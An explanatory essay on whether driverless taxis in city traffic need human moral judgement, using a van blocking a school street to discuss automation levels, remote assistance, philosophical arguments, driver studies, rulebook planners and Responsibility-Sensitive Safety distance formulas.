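# Whether autonomous vehicles require human moral oversight in complex urban traffic

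## What a driverless car decides and where people oversee it

In a driverless car, an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving. Companies now run such cars as taxis in ordinary city traffic, where a driver often has to weigh other people's safety, the law and everyone's time. Philosophers, engineers and regulators disagree about whether a person must make these judgements. Some want a person to make the difficult decisions, while others think good rules, testing and regulation are enough. A middle position is that a person should step in only when the rules don't cover a situation.

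An ordinary case illustrates the disagreement. At half past eight on a school morning, a delivery van stops just before the school gate, blocking the only lane on its side of the street. Its hazard lights are on and nobody is in the driver's seat. A driverless taxi carrying a passenger pulls up behind it. The taxi can get past only by crossing the solid centre line into the oncoming lane. Traffic law generally forbids this, though some places make an exception for a stationary obstruction. Most human drivers would wait a little, look, and drive slowly round the van.

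### From sensors to a path

The dynamic driving task is the technical name for the whole job of driving. NHTSA (2019), the US road safety regulator, defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that together can perform all of this task on a sustained basis. Developers have usually divided this task into stages.

The car first uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to maintain a running model of the street, including the van, the line, the parked cars and a cyclist coming the other way. The software also labels what it detects. Whether it labels the van as queuing or stopped for a delivery matters a good deal, because a queuing van will move off in a moment, while one whose driver has gone to deliver a parcel may stand there for ten minutes.

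The software then predicts what everything that can move is likely to do. The cyclist will probably ride straight on, and the van's door might open. No sensor can pick out a child completely hidden behind the van, so engineers have to design the software to allow for people it has not detected.

The planning software compares the paths open to the car, such as staying put, edging out for a better view or going round an obstacle, and scores each for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress. Some engineers give the planner a rulebook, a set of driving rules ranked by priority, to determine which rules it breaks when it cannot follow them all. A control stage turns the chosen path into steering and braking.

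Even the choice of speed in such a plan shifts risk between people. Suppose the brakes take half a second to take effect and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The stopping distance in metres is half the speed plus the speed squared divided by 14, with speed in metres per second. The car needs about 10 metres to stop at 20 mph and 1.5 metres at 5 mph, so the slower car can stop for many children whom the faster one would hit. But if passing the van takes 20 metres of the oncoming lane, the car spends nine seconds there at 5 mph and a little over two at 20 mph. Driving slowly therefore protects the hidden child but keeps the passenger and the cyclist at risk of a collision for longer. Someone has to set that trade-off, either by writing a number into the software or by choosing the driving data from which a model learns one.

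The stages are not always separate. GlobalAutoRegs, an index of working papers on United Nations vehicle rules, lists a Japanese paper of October 2026 on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. According to the paper, these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but there is concern that investigators can see little of how the model reached a decision, which makes it hard to find the cause of an accident. An end-to-end model may have no line of code that sets when the taxi is allowed to cross the centre line.

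### Level 4 and its limits

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE is an engineering body, and regulators have widely adopted its terms. Up to Level 2, a person drives with assistance. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals. The taxi behind the van is at Level 4, which means it can drive without a person ready to take over, but only within set places and conditions.

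The levels describe roles and give little information about skill. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Similarly, the label "Level 4" specifies who is supposed to be driving the taxi, but not how well it is driven.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, hours and speeds for which the developer has designed the system. A company could exclude this street at school opening time. If it does not, the system must handle the blocked lane. In setting the limits of the domain, the company is therefore choosing which awkward situations the car will meet.

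When a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a stop out of traffic. In an example from an earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and automatically summons help. The same document describes a Level 3 feature that encounters a crash scene on a motorway and prompts its user to drive round it, but a driverless taxi has no user to take over.

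The street has no shoulder either, so a car that simply halts behind the van blocks it a second time, perhaps with a school bus behind. The United Nations text calls the same idea a "mitigated risk condition". Regulators are still working out the details, and a British paper that GlobalAutoRegs dates to September 2026 sets out open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what should happen after a vehicle reaches it.

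Driverless taxis are now a regular service in some cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its whole fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and the company aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The Chinese company Baidu said its Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), though that figure seems to include places where Baidu is still only testing.

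The van outside the school involves two settings where fixed rules work poorly, loading areas and school zones. In loading areas, vans, taxis, buses and cyclists compete for the same stretch of kerb, and those that find no space tend to stop in a traffic lane. Near schools, children small enough to be hidden by a parked car may run out from behind it. Construction zones are difficult because their instructions are temporary and can conflict. Cones may direct traffic away from the painted lines, and a worker's hand signal may override both.

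### Four places for a person

A safety operator can sit in the car, watch the road and intervene, for example by taking the wheel and driving round the van. Developers often start this way in a new city. Trials of Baidu's cars began in the London borough of Brent in July 2026 with safety personnel on board, and Baidu and its partner Lyft aim to run vehicles there without onboard drivers during 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026).

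A person can also drive the car remotely, which means steering, braking or accelerating it from a distance. The remote driver would watch the street through the taxi's cameras and take it across the line from a desk. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) explains that SAE does not count this as automated driving because a human is doing the driving. Waymo does not rely on remote driving.

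In remote assistance, a distant person supplies information or advice while the automated driving system keeps control. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes how a driverless Level 4 car uses this help when it meets a novel or complex situation that the system cannot interpret, then proceeds on its own. For example, a taxi might send camera images with a query about whether a van is parked. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as excluding driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention, so an assistant who saw a child run out could not brake the car.

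Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's assistants, about 70 of whom were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, do not watch vehicles continuously. They respond to requests from the car, and the system can use or reject their advice. Under this design, people contribute judgement only when the software registers that it needs help. If it mistakes a parked van for part of a queue, or an unsafe gap for a safe one, no one is alerted at the time.

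"Advice" can also go beyond reporting a fact, such as that the van is parked. BSI's definition lets an assistant give the system revised goals or tasks, and a person who tells the taxi to go round has in effect decided that crossing the line is acceptable. The official terms for remote support are still unsettled. A British paper of October 2026 in the GlobalAutoRegs index lists two further kinds, observing a fleet without driving it and switching off a car's automated features remotely. It also suggests that regulators may need rules for how a car should perform when the remote support it expects does not arrive.

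Engineering oversight is the control that people exercise before and after a trip, through design rules, testing, incident review, recalls and regulation. Months before the van parked, people decided whether the taxi's software could cross a solid line, how long it had to wait first, and how fast it could drive beside a school. After the trip, they can study the recording of what the taxi did. If the software has a safety defect, the company files a software recall, which is a formal notice to the US road safety regulator, and normally fixes the defect with an update.

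The first global regulations for such systems, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, work mostly at this level. They require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems over the product's whole life, to show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the product poses no unreasonable risk, and to keep monitoring it in service, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Cars must also record safety-relevant data, and the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, adds that the rules set this safety objective without prescribing how to engineer the system. The rules therefore leave largely to the manufacturer and local traffic law whether a taxi should cross the line to pass a parked van.

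Engineering oversight reaches further than oversight at the other places, because a software setting applies to every car in the fleet, while a driver who crosses the line decides only for that one occasion. The philosopher Himmelreich writes in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* that "Algorithms become policy". Every driverless service already has some engineering oversight, so the practical dispute is whether it also needs a person at one of the other places.

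### Three claims about the blocked lane

People debating this often treat three separate claims as one: that going around the van is a moral decision, that only a human can make it well, and that the human must make it during the trip.

Moral judgement means deciding what one owes to others when their interests conflict, including when a rule should give way. Even going round the van involves moral judgement, because the child, the cyclist, the passenger and the drivers stuck behind have different interests, and the rule against crossing the solid line might have to give way. Himmelreich, who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, expected to discuss whose life a car should save in an unavoidable crash. Instead, they discussed how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing, which Himmelreich came to think was the harder question. Any car moving faster than walking pace may be unable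 to stop for a child who runs out at the last second, but a city would hardly function if cars moved at walking pace, so someone has to choose how much safety to trade for mobility.

A machine with well-chosen limits can make a moral decision as well as a tired driver who is late for work, or better. Human drivers are not always fair. Himmelreich cites researchers in Portland who found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones. A person can accept that the blocked lane raises a moral question and still use evidence, including crash records, to compare human and machine drivers.

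Even if only people can properly weigh a child's safety against road users' convenience, they can do so before the trip. A council that sets a 20 mph limit outside a school makes this kind of judgement once for every driver who passes. Engineers and regulators could set the conditions for crossing a solid line in the same way. It is harder to judge in advance a case that nobody foresaw, such as a police officer waving the taxi on while a teacher holds up a hand to stop it. Whether anyone has to be available during the trip depends partly on how often such cases arise and whether it is acceptable for the taxi to wait when they do.

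The claim about timing can also rest on accountability. Someone might think the software judges as well as any driver and still want a person involved who answers for the result. Philosophers discuss this as meaningful human control, which requires that a system's behaviour respond to relevant human reasons and be traceable to a responsible person. This condition does not specify when the person must be involved, so a safety operator with a hand near the wheel might satisfy it, and so might an engineer who approved the rule for solid lines a year earlier.

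If a human has to make the moral judgement but can make it before the trip, it should be found in the design rules, tests and audits, and the taxi does not need anyone in the driver's seat. If a human has to make it during the trip, someone must be on board, at remote controls or at least on call. Being on call is the weakest of these arrangements because it depends on the software to detect when a moral question has come up.

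## The case that human moral judgement is needed

People already set the limits within which a driverless taxi drives. Those who argue that more human moral judgement is needed must therefore show either that a person must also weigh the interests at stake during the trip, or that software cannot weigh them at all. Philosophers developed much of this argument while writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, and not all of it applies to a taxi in city traffic.

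### Ordinary driving shares out risk

Writers on driverless cars long focused on the trolley case, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car can only determine who gets hurt. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that it is much use to engineers, because a car with enough control to select a victim can often avoid the crash, and a car going too fast to avoid it may have no control left. Himmelreich looks instead at busy junctions, pedestrian crossings with poor visibility, and turns across oncoming traffic.

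The argument has two premises. The first is that any way of driving through ordinary traffic leaves some people with more risk or delay and others with less. The second is that deciding who should bear a risk or delay, when people's interests conflict, is a moral decision. It follows that drivers make moral decisions all the time, not only in emergencies. To show that an autonomous vehicle needs a human driver, the argument needs a third premise, that only a person in the vehicle can make these decisions well.

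Even a car's position within its lane supports the first premise. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* points out that a car that gives trucks a wide berth moves closer to whoever is on its other side, and so transfers some risk to them without their consent or even their knowledge. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) argues that vehicles distribute risk in regular traffic whether or not anyone has explicitly programmed them to. Engineers cannot avoid the problem by making the car brake whenever it is in doubt. A taxi that waits ten minutes behind the van delays its passenger and everyone behind, and one of those drivers may lose patience and overtake both vehicles.

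These small choices have large effects when a whole fleet makes them. Suppose each of Waymo's roughly 51,000 daily rides in California passes 20 pedestrian crossings, and the company makes its cars approach each one more gently, which adds two seconds. Passengers would lose about 570 hours a day in total. If the change prevents one injury in every 100 million approaches, the fleet would prevent an injury about every 98 days, with some 55,000 hours of delay over that time. Even if it never calculates these figures, the company has to decide whether preventing an injury justifies that much delay, which no individual driver ever has to do.

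Himmelreich argues that because people disagree deeply about how to trade safety against mobility, noise or emissions, and one setting will govern thousands of cars, a community has to find a political settlement that people with different values can live with. This is a good reply to those who want a human driver, since leaving the choice to whoever is driving would not produce such a settlement. Drivers' willingness to yield varies from place to place and with the pedestrian's age, race and income. In the Portland research, more cars drove past black pedestrians, who also waited a third longer to cross. Some writers have proposed letting passengers adjust the settings, perhaps for a fee, so that someone late for a meeting could pay for a faster ride. The people outside the car, as well as those in it, should decide whether to allow this.

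This reply succeeds for situations that recur every day. The two premises are sound, but a public body can set an approach speed in advance, as a council does with a speed limit, and probably more carefully than a driver could in the moment. Situations that nobody anticipated are harder to settle this way.

### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that no machine could handle such situations as a moral agent would. They were writing about weapons, but their reasoning covers any machine. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) lays it out in three lines, which apply to a driving system as follows:

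1. A driving system can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore a driving system cannot exercise moral judgement.

Several philosophers have defended the second premise. John McDowell, following Aristotle, held that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part, so any moral code, however subtly drafted, will eventually seem wrong in some case if applied mechanically. Jonathan Dancy went further, arguing that moral judgement always responds to the particular case and that general principles play no part in it. Others accept moral principles but think that a person must already have judgement to use them.

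It is hard to write a rule for the blocked lane that covers every case. "Cross the solid line if the van is parked and the oncoming lane is clear" doesn't account for the van's driver coming back with the keys out, a teacher starting to lead a class across, or an ambulance coming up behind. Each needs its own exception, and the exceptions can conflict. Himmelreich finds the same problem in an instruction as simple as "slow down", because how much to slow depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are in that neighbourhood at that hour. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, adds that city traffic has many unwritten rules, that human drivers often bend the written ones, and that a car that never bends them can be inefficient and annoying.

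The best reply rejects the first premise. Engineers don't have to state a principle before software can follow it, because a machine-learning system can infer patterns from many examples. People seem to learn much of their driving this way too. An experienced driver can often tell that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb but would struggle to explain how in writing. Developers of learned driving models hope to capture this skill. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that their conclusion holds for all future AI, but Philosophical Disquisitions warns that claims about what AI can never do have tended to turn out false.

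A system that learns by imitating human drivers may also pick up their habit of yielding less readily to some people than to others, and its choices can be as hard to explain as those of any end-to-end model. Another problem, which Himmelreich mentions, is that pedestrians may learn to exploit cars that always stop for them. Recordings of human drivers contain few examples of that behaviour.

The argument gives a practical reason for caution about rare cases. If a situation is so unusual that no one thought to write a rule for it, the training data probably contain few examples of it either. But the argument does not prove that machines can never do what moral judgement does.

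### The German commission's rule on dilemmas

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister, accepted a limited version of the claim that moral decisions are hard to reduce to rules. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives, a consumer advocate and a Catholic bishop.

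The eighth of the commission's 20 rules deals with genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. These decisions depend on the specific situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it. The commission concluded that nobody can clearly standardise such decisions or program them to be beyond ethical question. It also concluded that software cannot replace a conscientious driver who can judge what is right.

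Its reasoning was partly legal. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards, knowing the special circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to judge it in advance and in general terms.

The commission was thinking mainly of Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, so the rule is not a demand that a human drive, although it could be read that way on its own. The commission was prepared to see these vehicles licensed if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and it said that introducing more highly automated systems might be an ethical requirement where they could reduce harm. It also said that in an emergency a vehicle must reach a safe condition without human assistance. It wanted to prevent dilemmas through defensive driving, better sensors and brakes, and limits on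 where the cars operate. It also wanted an independent public agency to study accidents systematically and draw lessons from them.

The commission itself codified several moral rules. Software must put human life before animals and property, and must never select victims by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. Those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission therefore left only a small class of decisions, those between one life and another, as impossible to standardise. The blocked lane is not usually one of them, because the taxi can wait.

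### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that anyone who decides matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons. In their view, a machine cannot act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs or concerns. They conclude that there is something wrong with letting a machine decide such matters, even when it decides correctly. They would therefore object even to software that always did what a good driver would do.

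To illustrate this, they describe a sociopathic soldier in a passage that Dombrovszki quotes at length. The soldier fights in a just war, attacks only legitimate targets and uses no more force than the rules allow, but does not count anyone's suffering as a reason against anything. They think readers who are uneasy about sending such a soldier to war should be just as uneasy about sending a machine. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, likewise find it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy, which people need to make moral decisions.

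The three philosophers mostly exempt driverless cars from their argument, saying that cars have a peaceful purpose and will rarely face lethal decisions. Even so, they want "a high bar" for any AI that makes morally serious decisions, and suspect that no autonomous system could meet it. Dombrovszki considers the exemption weak, partly because the philosophers never say how many lethal decisions would be too many. Himmelreich's argument weakens it further, because if a driverless taxi distributes a small risk of death every time it approaches a crossing, it makes morally serious decisions throughout the day.

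For a child crossing in front of the taxi, though, it matters most that the taxi stops. Philosophical Disquisitions summarises three kinds of mistake that Purves and colleagues distinguish. In driving, an empirical mistake would be failing to notice the child, a moral mistake would be giving the child's safety too little weight, and a practical mistake would be braking too late. A machine might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than a person and yet never act for a moral reason. The blog gives the example of a soldier of sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. The figures are invented, but if drivers and cars differed similarly, requiring a human driver would endanger more pedestrians for the sake of better motives. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection.

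Besides, most human drivers brake out of habit and seldom out of moral reflection. At least within range of a speed camera, a driver who slows down near a school only because of the camera protects the children as well as one who cares about them.

That qualification shows one way motives matter to the person crossing. A driver who cares about children will probably slow down even where there is no camera, and in situations that no rule covers. But this is a point about reliability, so tests and crash records are relevant, and a machine could in principle be as reliable. Motives can also matter after a collision. An injured person may want to know that somebody had thought about their safety, and to hear from that person what went wrong. Dombrovszki points out that in an army the commanders are responsible for an order, so it may be enough for them to have the right intentions. The engineers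 and managers who decide how fast a taxi passes a school could fill the same role.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The demand for an explanation leads to the argument from answerability, which holds that when a decision injures someone, there must be a person who can justly answer for it. If a machine made the decision, no such person exists. A human must therefore make each decision that could injure someone.

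Philosophers call the absence of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap. Dombrovszki follows Robert Sparrow's work on weapons in considering who might be held responsible. The machine cannot understand what it did, and nobody can meaningfully punish it. The programmers could not predict what a learning system would do. They also work in large teams whose members rarely understand the whole product, and some of their code may have been written for a different product. The person who sent the machine out probably knows even less about how it will behave. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* explores the more unusual option of building military robots that can interpret and respond to human blame.

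For taxis, the company is a more obvious candidate to hold responsible. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving held that accountability moves from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators, and to the public bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. Its rules also require companies to keep monitoring and improving systems they have already delivered. An injured pedestrian does not have to find the engineer who wrote a particular line of code, because the company chose to run the taxi past a school at half past eight. The company can also produce the recording of the collision, pay damages and change every car in the fleet, which is more than most individual drivers could do.

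However, financial liability alone can lead a company to treat people unfairly. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependants have lost. Himmelreich notes that a manufacturer that wants to limit its payouts has an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. A human driver is unlikely to make that calculation, but a company with a fleet and a map of average incomes easily could. Regulators would need to be able to inspect the cars' settings and forbid this.

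A safety operator in the car would not solve that problem. The operator did not choose the settings and might not know them, so it would be unfair to hold the operator responsible for them. The argument does support keeping a record of who approved each important setting and why, which would also help to satisfy the tracing condition in meaningful human control. If a company pays every claim but cannot say who decided how its cars pass schools, part of the gap remains open.

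### What drivers told researchers in North Carolina

The arguments so far are from principle. A group at North Carolina State University has collected evidence about how people judge driving, starting with professional drivers. For *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues (2022) interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers between December 2019 and March 2020. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes and began by discussing a split-second decision that had prevented something bad.

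Every driver brought up safety. The Uber and Lyft drivers thought that human intuition handled pedestrians better than automation could. One described people running out in front of the car during a conversation with a passenger, and suspected that Waymo was testing in Scottsdale, Arizona, because its streets form a grid and the heat keeps pedestrians and cyclists away. Drivers also pointed out that they can step in or call the authorities if one passenger threatens another. The truck drivers worried more about bad weather. One expected automation to come first on interstate highways, where there are no pedestrians.

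Such interviews are good at finding problems that engineers might overlook, such as the threatened passenger. They cannot show how often a car misjudges a pedestrian, or whether a human would have done better. The nine drivers were volunteers whose own work was at stake, and almost all of them thought automation was at least ten years away, but driverless taxis arrived well before 2030. Dubljević and colleagues want policymakers to take drivers' experience seriously, but do not think drivers should determine the policy.

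### Rating the driver, the deed and the outcome

The same university's experimental work began as a criticism of the Moral Machine, an online study that gathered 39.61 million decisions about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) object that the Moral Machine's dilemmas offer only two options, feel like a video game and leave out the driver's character. They propose studying everyday decisions instead, presented in virtual reality so that participants respond more as they would on a real street.

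NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the 'Trolley Problem'* describes seven scenarios based on the agent-deed-consequence model, according to which people judge an action by who did it and with what intention, what they did, and how it turned out. In one scenario, a parent driving a child to school comes to a traffic light. The parent is either caring or abusive, either brakes at the yellow light or runs a red one, and either arrives on time or causes an accident, which makes eight versions of the story. Participants rate how moral the driver's behaviour was on a scale from one to ten. The 2023 paper presents the method, which the researchers had only piloted by then.

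Two years later, *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini, Cacace and colleagues, 2025) reported results from a simpler version that used written stories, based on answers from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read one version of the school run and one version of a story about a son taking his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital. The driver's character, the deed and the consequence each affected how acceptable participants found the behaviour, and some of these effects depended on one another. The researchers did not find the difference they had expected, which was that philosophers who favour duties would give more weight to the deed and those who favour good outcomes would give more weight to the consequence.

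Dubljević said in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* that the findings can be generalised and that the technique has "tremendous potential for AI training". That is optimistic. Only 37 of the 274 philosophers fell into the duty-based group, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Philosophers may also judge differently from other people, and his team plans to test broader populations in several languages.

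Training a car on such ratings would raise two further problems. Participants judged the same action more harshly when it ended badly, but a planner has to act before anyone knows the outcome. Engineers would need to remove the effect of luck from the ratings, or the car would learn that running a light is more acceptable when nothing goes wrong. The second problem is that the ratings also reflect the driver's character, and a self-driving taxi can't be a caring or abusive parent. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may still see virtues and vices in a car's driving style, and cite a simulator study in which people's trust depended on whether the car drove aggressively or prudently.

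The experiments are limited evidence that a human is needed, because all the drivers in the stories were human and participants never compared a person's decision with a machine's. A direct test would show people both kinds of decision in the same situations without revealing which was which. The results do suggest that a car which only obeys rules and avoids crashes would lack something people care about when they judge a driver. But the researchers want to use these judgements to build algorithms for driverless cars, which would require people to be able to supply the moral judgement in advance.

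### Ambulances and livelihoods

Trade unions have pushed hardest for a person in the car. In October 2025 the Teamsters, who represent many professional drivers, rallied outside Boston's city hall with a coalition called Labor United Against Waymo. They urged the city council to pass an ordinance that would commission a study of autonomous vehicles before the city wrote rules for them. Speakers argued about both safety and jobs, often together.

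Abby O'Brien, a paramedic and union member who regularly takes patients to Boston hospitals, said that robotaxis could kill people if they blocked an ambulance, froze in place or failed to yield. O'Brien wanted to "keep trained human operators behind the wheel".

The claim that driverless taxis delay ambulances concerns a real danger, and evidence can support or undermine it. Researchers could count how often these delays happen and compare the taxis with human drivers on the same streets. If the taxis did worse, the city would still have to determine which remedy worked best. An operator on board could move a stuck car at once. Better software might keep it from getting stuck, and remote assistance might free it, though perhaps too slowly for the patient. The danger of delaying ambulances would justify requiring an operator in every taxi only if operators did clearly better than the alternatives.

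Tom Mari, president of the union's Local 25, made the case about jobs. He called driverless vehicles a threat to the livelihoods of professional drivers across Massachusetts and said that they served only "out-of-state Big Tech billionaires". He also called them a threat to public safety, but the objection about jobs is independent of the paramedic's worry about delayed ambulances, and resolving one would not resolve the other.

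Nine drivers interviewed by Dubljević and colleagues gave the argument about jobs more support. Experts in an earlier study had called driving work "unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy", which would make its disappearance less of a loss, but none of the nine agreed. They enjoyed the work and thought it was good for themselves and for society. The truck drivers depended on it for a living, while the Uber and Lyft drivers mostly used it to supplement other income. Losing such work is also a moral matter, because it concerns how a society divides the gains and losses from a new technology. But it gives no reason to think that a human would judge the blocked lane better. A city that wanted to protect drivers could slow the introduction of the taxis, or tax them and pay for retraining. If it instead required an operator in every car to preserve jobs, it would have to defend that as labour policy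 rather than as a way to supply moral judgement.

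## The case that engineering rules are enough

People who think engineering rules are enough usually accept that driving past a school involves moral choices, but they think people should make those choices beforehand, in public and with time to think, and the vehicle should then apply them consistently. A driver stuck behind a van has a few seconds to decide, a poor view and may be in a hurry, whereas a regulator has months to hear from parents, cyclists and delivery firms. Engineers can also test a proposed rule on recordings of thousands of streets before any car follows it.

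Consistency also makes the choices easier to inspect. Few drivers could say how much room they leave when they pass a cyclist, and one who promises to leave more may not keep doing so. In a driverless taxi that follows written rules, that distance is a setting that an engineer can look up and a regulator can order the company to change. But a bad setting affects every car at once, so the argument depends on a good procedure for choosing and correcting the rules.

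### Ranking the rules at the blocked lane

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the rulebooks that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule is a function that takes an outcome, meaning the full paths of the car and everyone around it, and returns a number. The number is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. A speed rule might return the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed. A collision rule might return the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible. The method forbids no outcome outright, because the car must still act when every available outcome is bad.

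The rules are then ranked by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-priority rule less badly. When each rule has its own rank, this works like sorting words alphabetically. The planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

For the taxi behind the van, suppose the order is to avoid injury, keep one metre clear of the van, stay behind the solid line, and make progress. The software expects the van to stand there for ten minutes. The planner compares three manoeuvres, with invented figures:

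| Manoeuvre | Injury | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Pass close | 0 | 0.7 m | 0.8 m | 9 seconds |
| Pass wide | 0 | 0 | 1.5 m | 9 seconds |

The planner chooses to wait. All three manoeuvres are equal on injury, so it next compares clearance and rejects passing close, which leaves too little. Waiting and passing wide are equal on clearance, but waiting keeps the taxi behind the line. That settles the choice before the planner compares delays, so the taxi would stay behind the van for ten minutes, or all day if the van had broken down.

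Ranking progress above the solid-line rule would get the taxi moving, but would also let it cross solid lines to save two seconds behind a slow bus. Censi and colleagues use a separate rule against being blocked, which they rank highest in a small example about passing an obstacle. Outside a school, it would have to rank below avoiding injury. Suppose the rule counts any time beyond 30 seconds that the taxi spends behind a stationary obstruction. Waiting then violates the rule by nine and a half minutes, while both ways of passing satisfy it, and the taxi passes wide because that keeps the full clearance. If the software predicted that the van would leave within 30 seconds, waiting would also satisfy the new rule, and the taxi would again wait. A wrong prediction about whether the van is parked therefore changes what the taxi does.

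If the solid line is instead ranked above clearance, the taxi passes close to the van, because that puts less of the taxi into the oncoming lane. Censi and colleagues tried both orders on the planner of a Renault Zoe research car approaching a stationary vehicle. The planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked first, but stayed inside the lane and passed too close when lane keeping did. In the school street, whoever ranks these two rules decides whether the extra space goes to the van driver, who may be about to step out, or to the cyclist coming the other way.

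The scores in the table apply when the planner has a clear view of the oncoming lane, but a tall van may hide most of it. A car could be approaching unseen, so passing no longer scores zero for injury. Suppose the software estimates a one-in-a-million chance of injury if the taxi pulls out and none if it waits. Avoiding injury is the top rule, so the taxi must keep waiting however long it has stood there, even if the chance were one in a billion. A car that followed such a ranking literally would hardly ever pull out of a side road.

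Engineers can avoid this by choosing a level of risk to treat as zero, which is itself a moral decision. They can also let the taxi creep forward at walking pace, slightly over the line, until its cameras can see past the van. The taxi then passes wide if enough of the lane is empty to bring the injury score below the threshold, and stays where it is if a car is coming. The original rulebooks compared definite outcomes, and researchers are still extending them to uncertain ones, as in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026).

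### Safe distance and the duty of care

How much empty lane the taxi needs depends on what other drivers can be expected to do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at the company Mobileye. RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for the worst that everyone else might do could never drive anywhere, so the law expects drivers to prepare only for what is reasonable, which RSS defines numerically.

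The model formalises five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others have not given them. They should be careful where they cannot see far. If they can avoid an accident without causing another, they must.

For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where

- d is the gap in metres between the front of the following car and the back of the lead car (if the formula gives a negative number, d is zero);
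- v is the speed of the following car and u the speed of the lead car, in metres per second;
- ρ is the following car's response time in seconds;
- a is the most that the following car might accelerate during that time;
- b is the least that it will brake afterwards;
- B is the most that the lead car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it reacts, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up. The third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the lead car covers while stopping.

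Suppose one car is following another, both at 11 m/s (about 25 mph). The following car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The following car covers 5.75 metres before it brakes and 18 metres while braking, and the lead car stops in 7.6 metres, so the safe gap is about 16 metres.

If the following car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, on the same street and at the same speeds, its braking distance falls to 12 metres and the safe gap to about 10. By promising harder braking, the company gets a shorter gap, which lets more cars use the road. But harder braking jolts the passengers more in an emergency, gives the driver behind less time to react, and may be impossible on ice. Both gaps count as safe under the model, so choosing the braking rate b partly determines who bears which risk.

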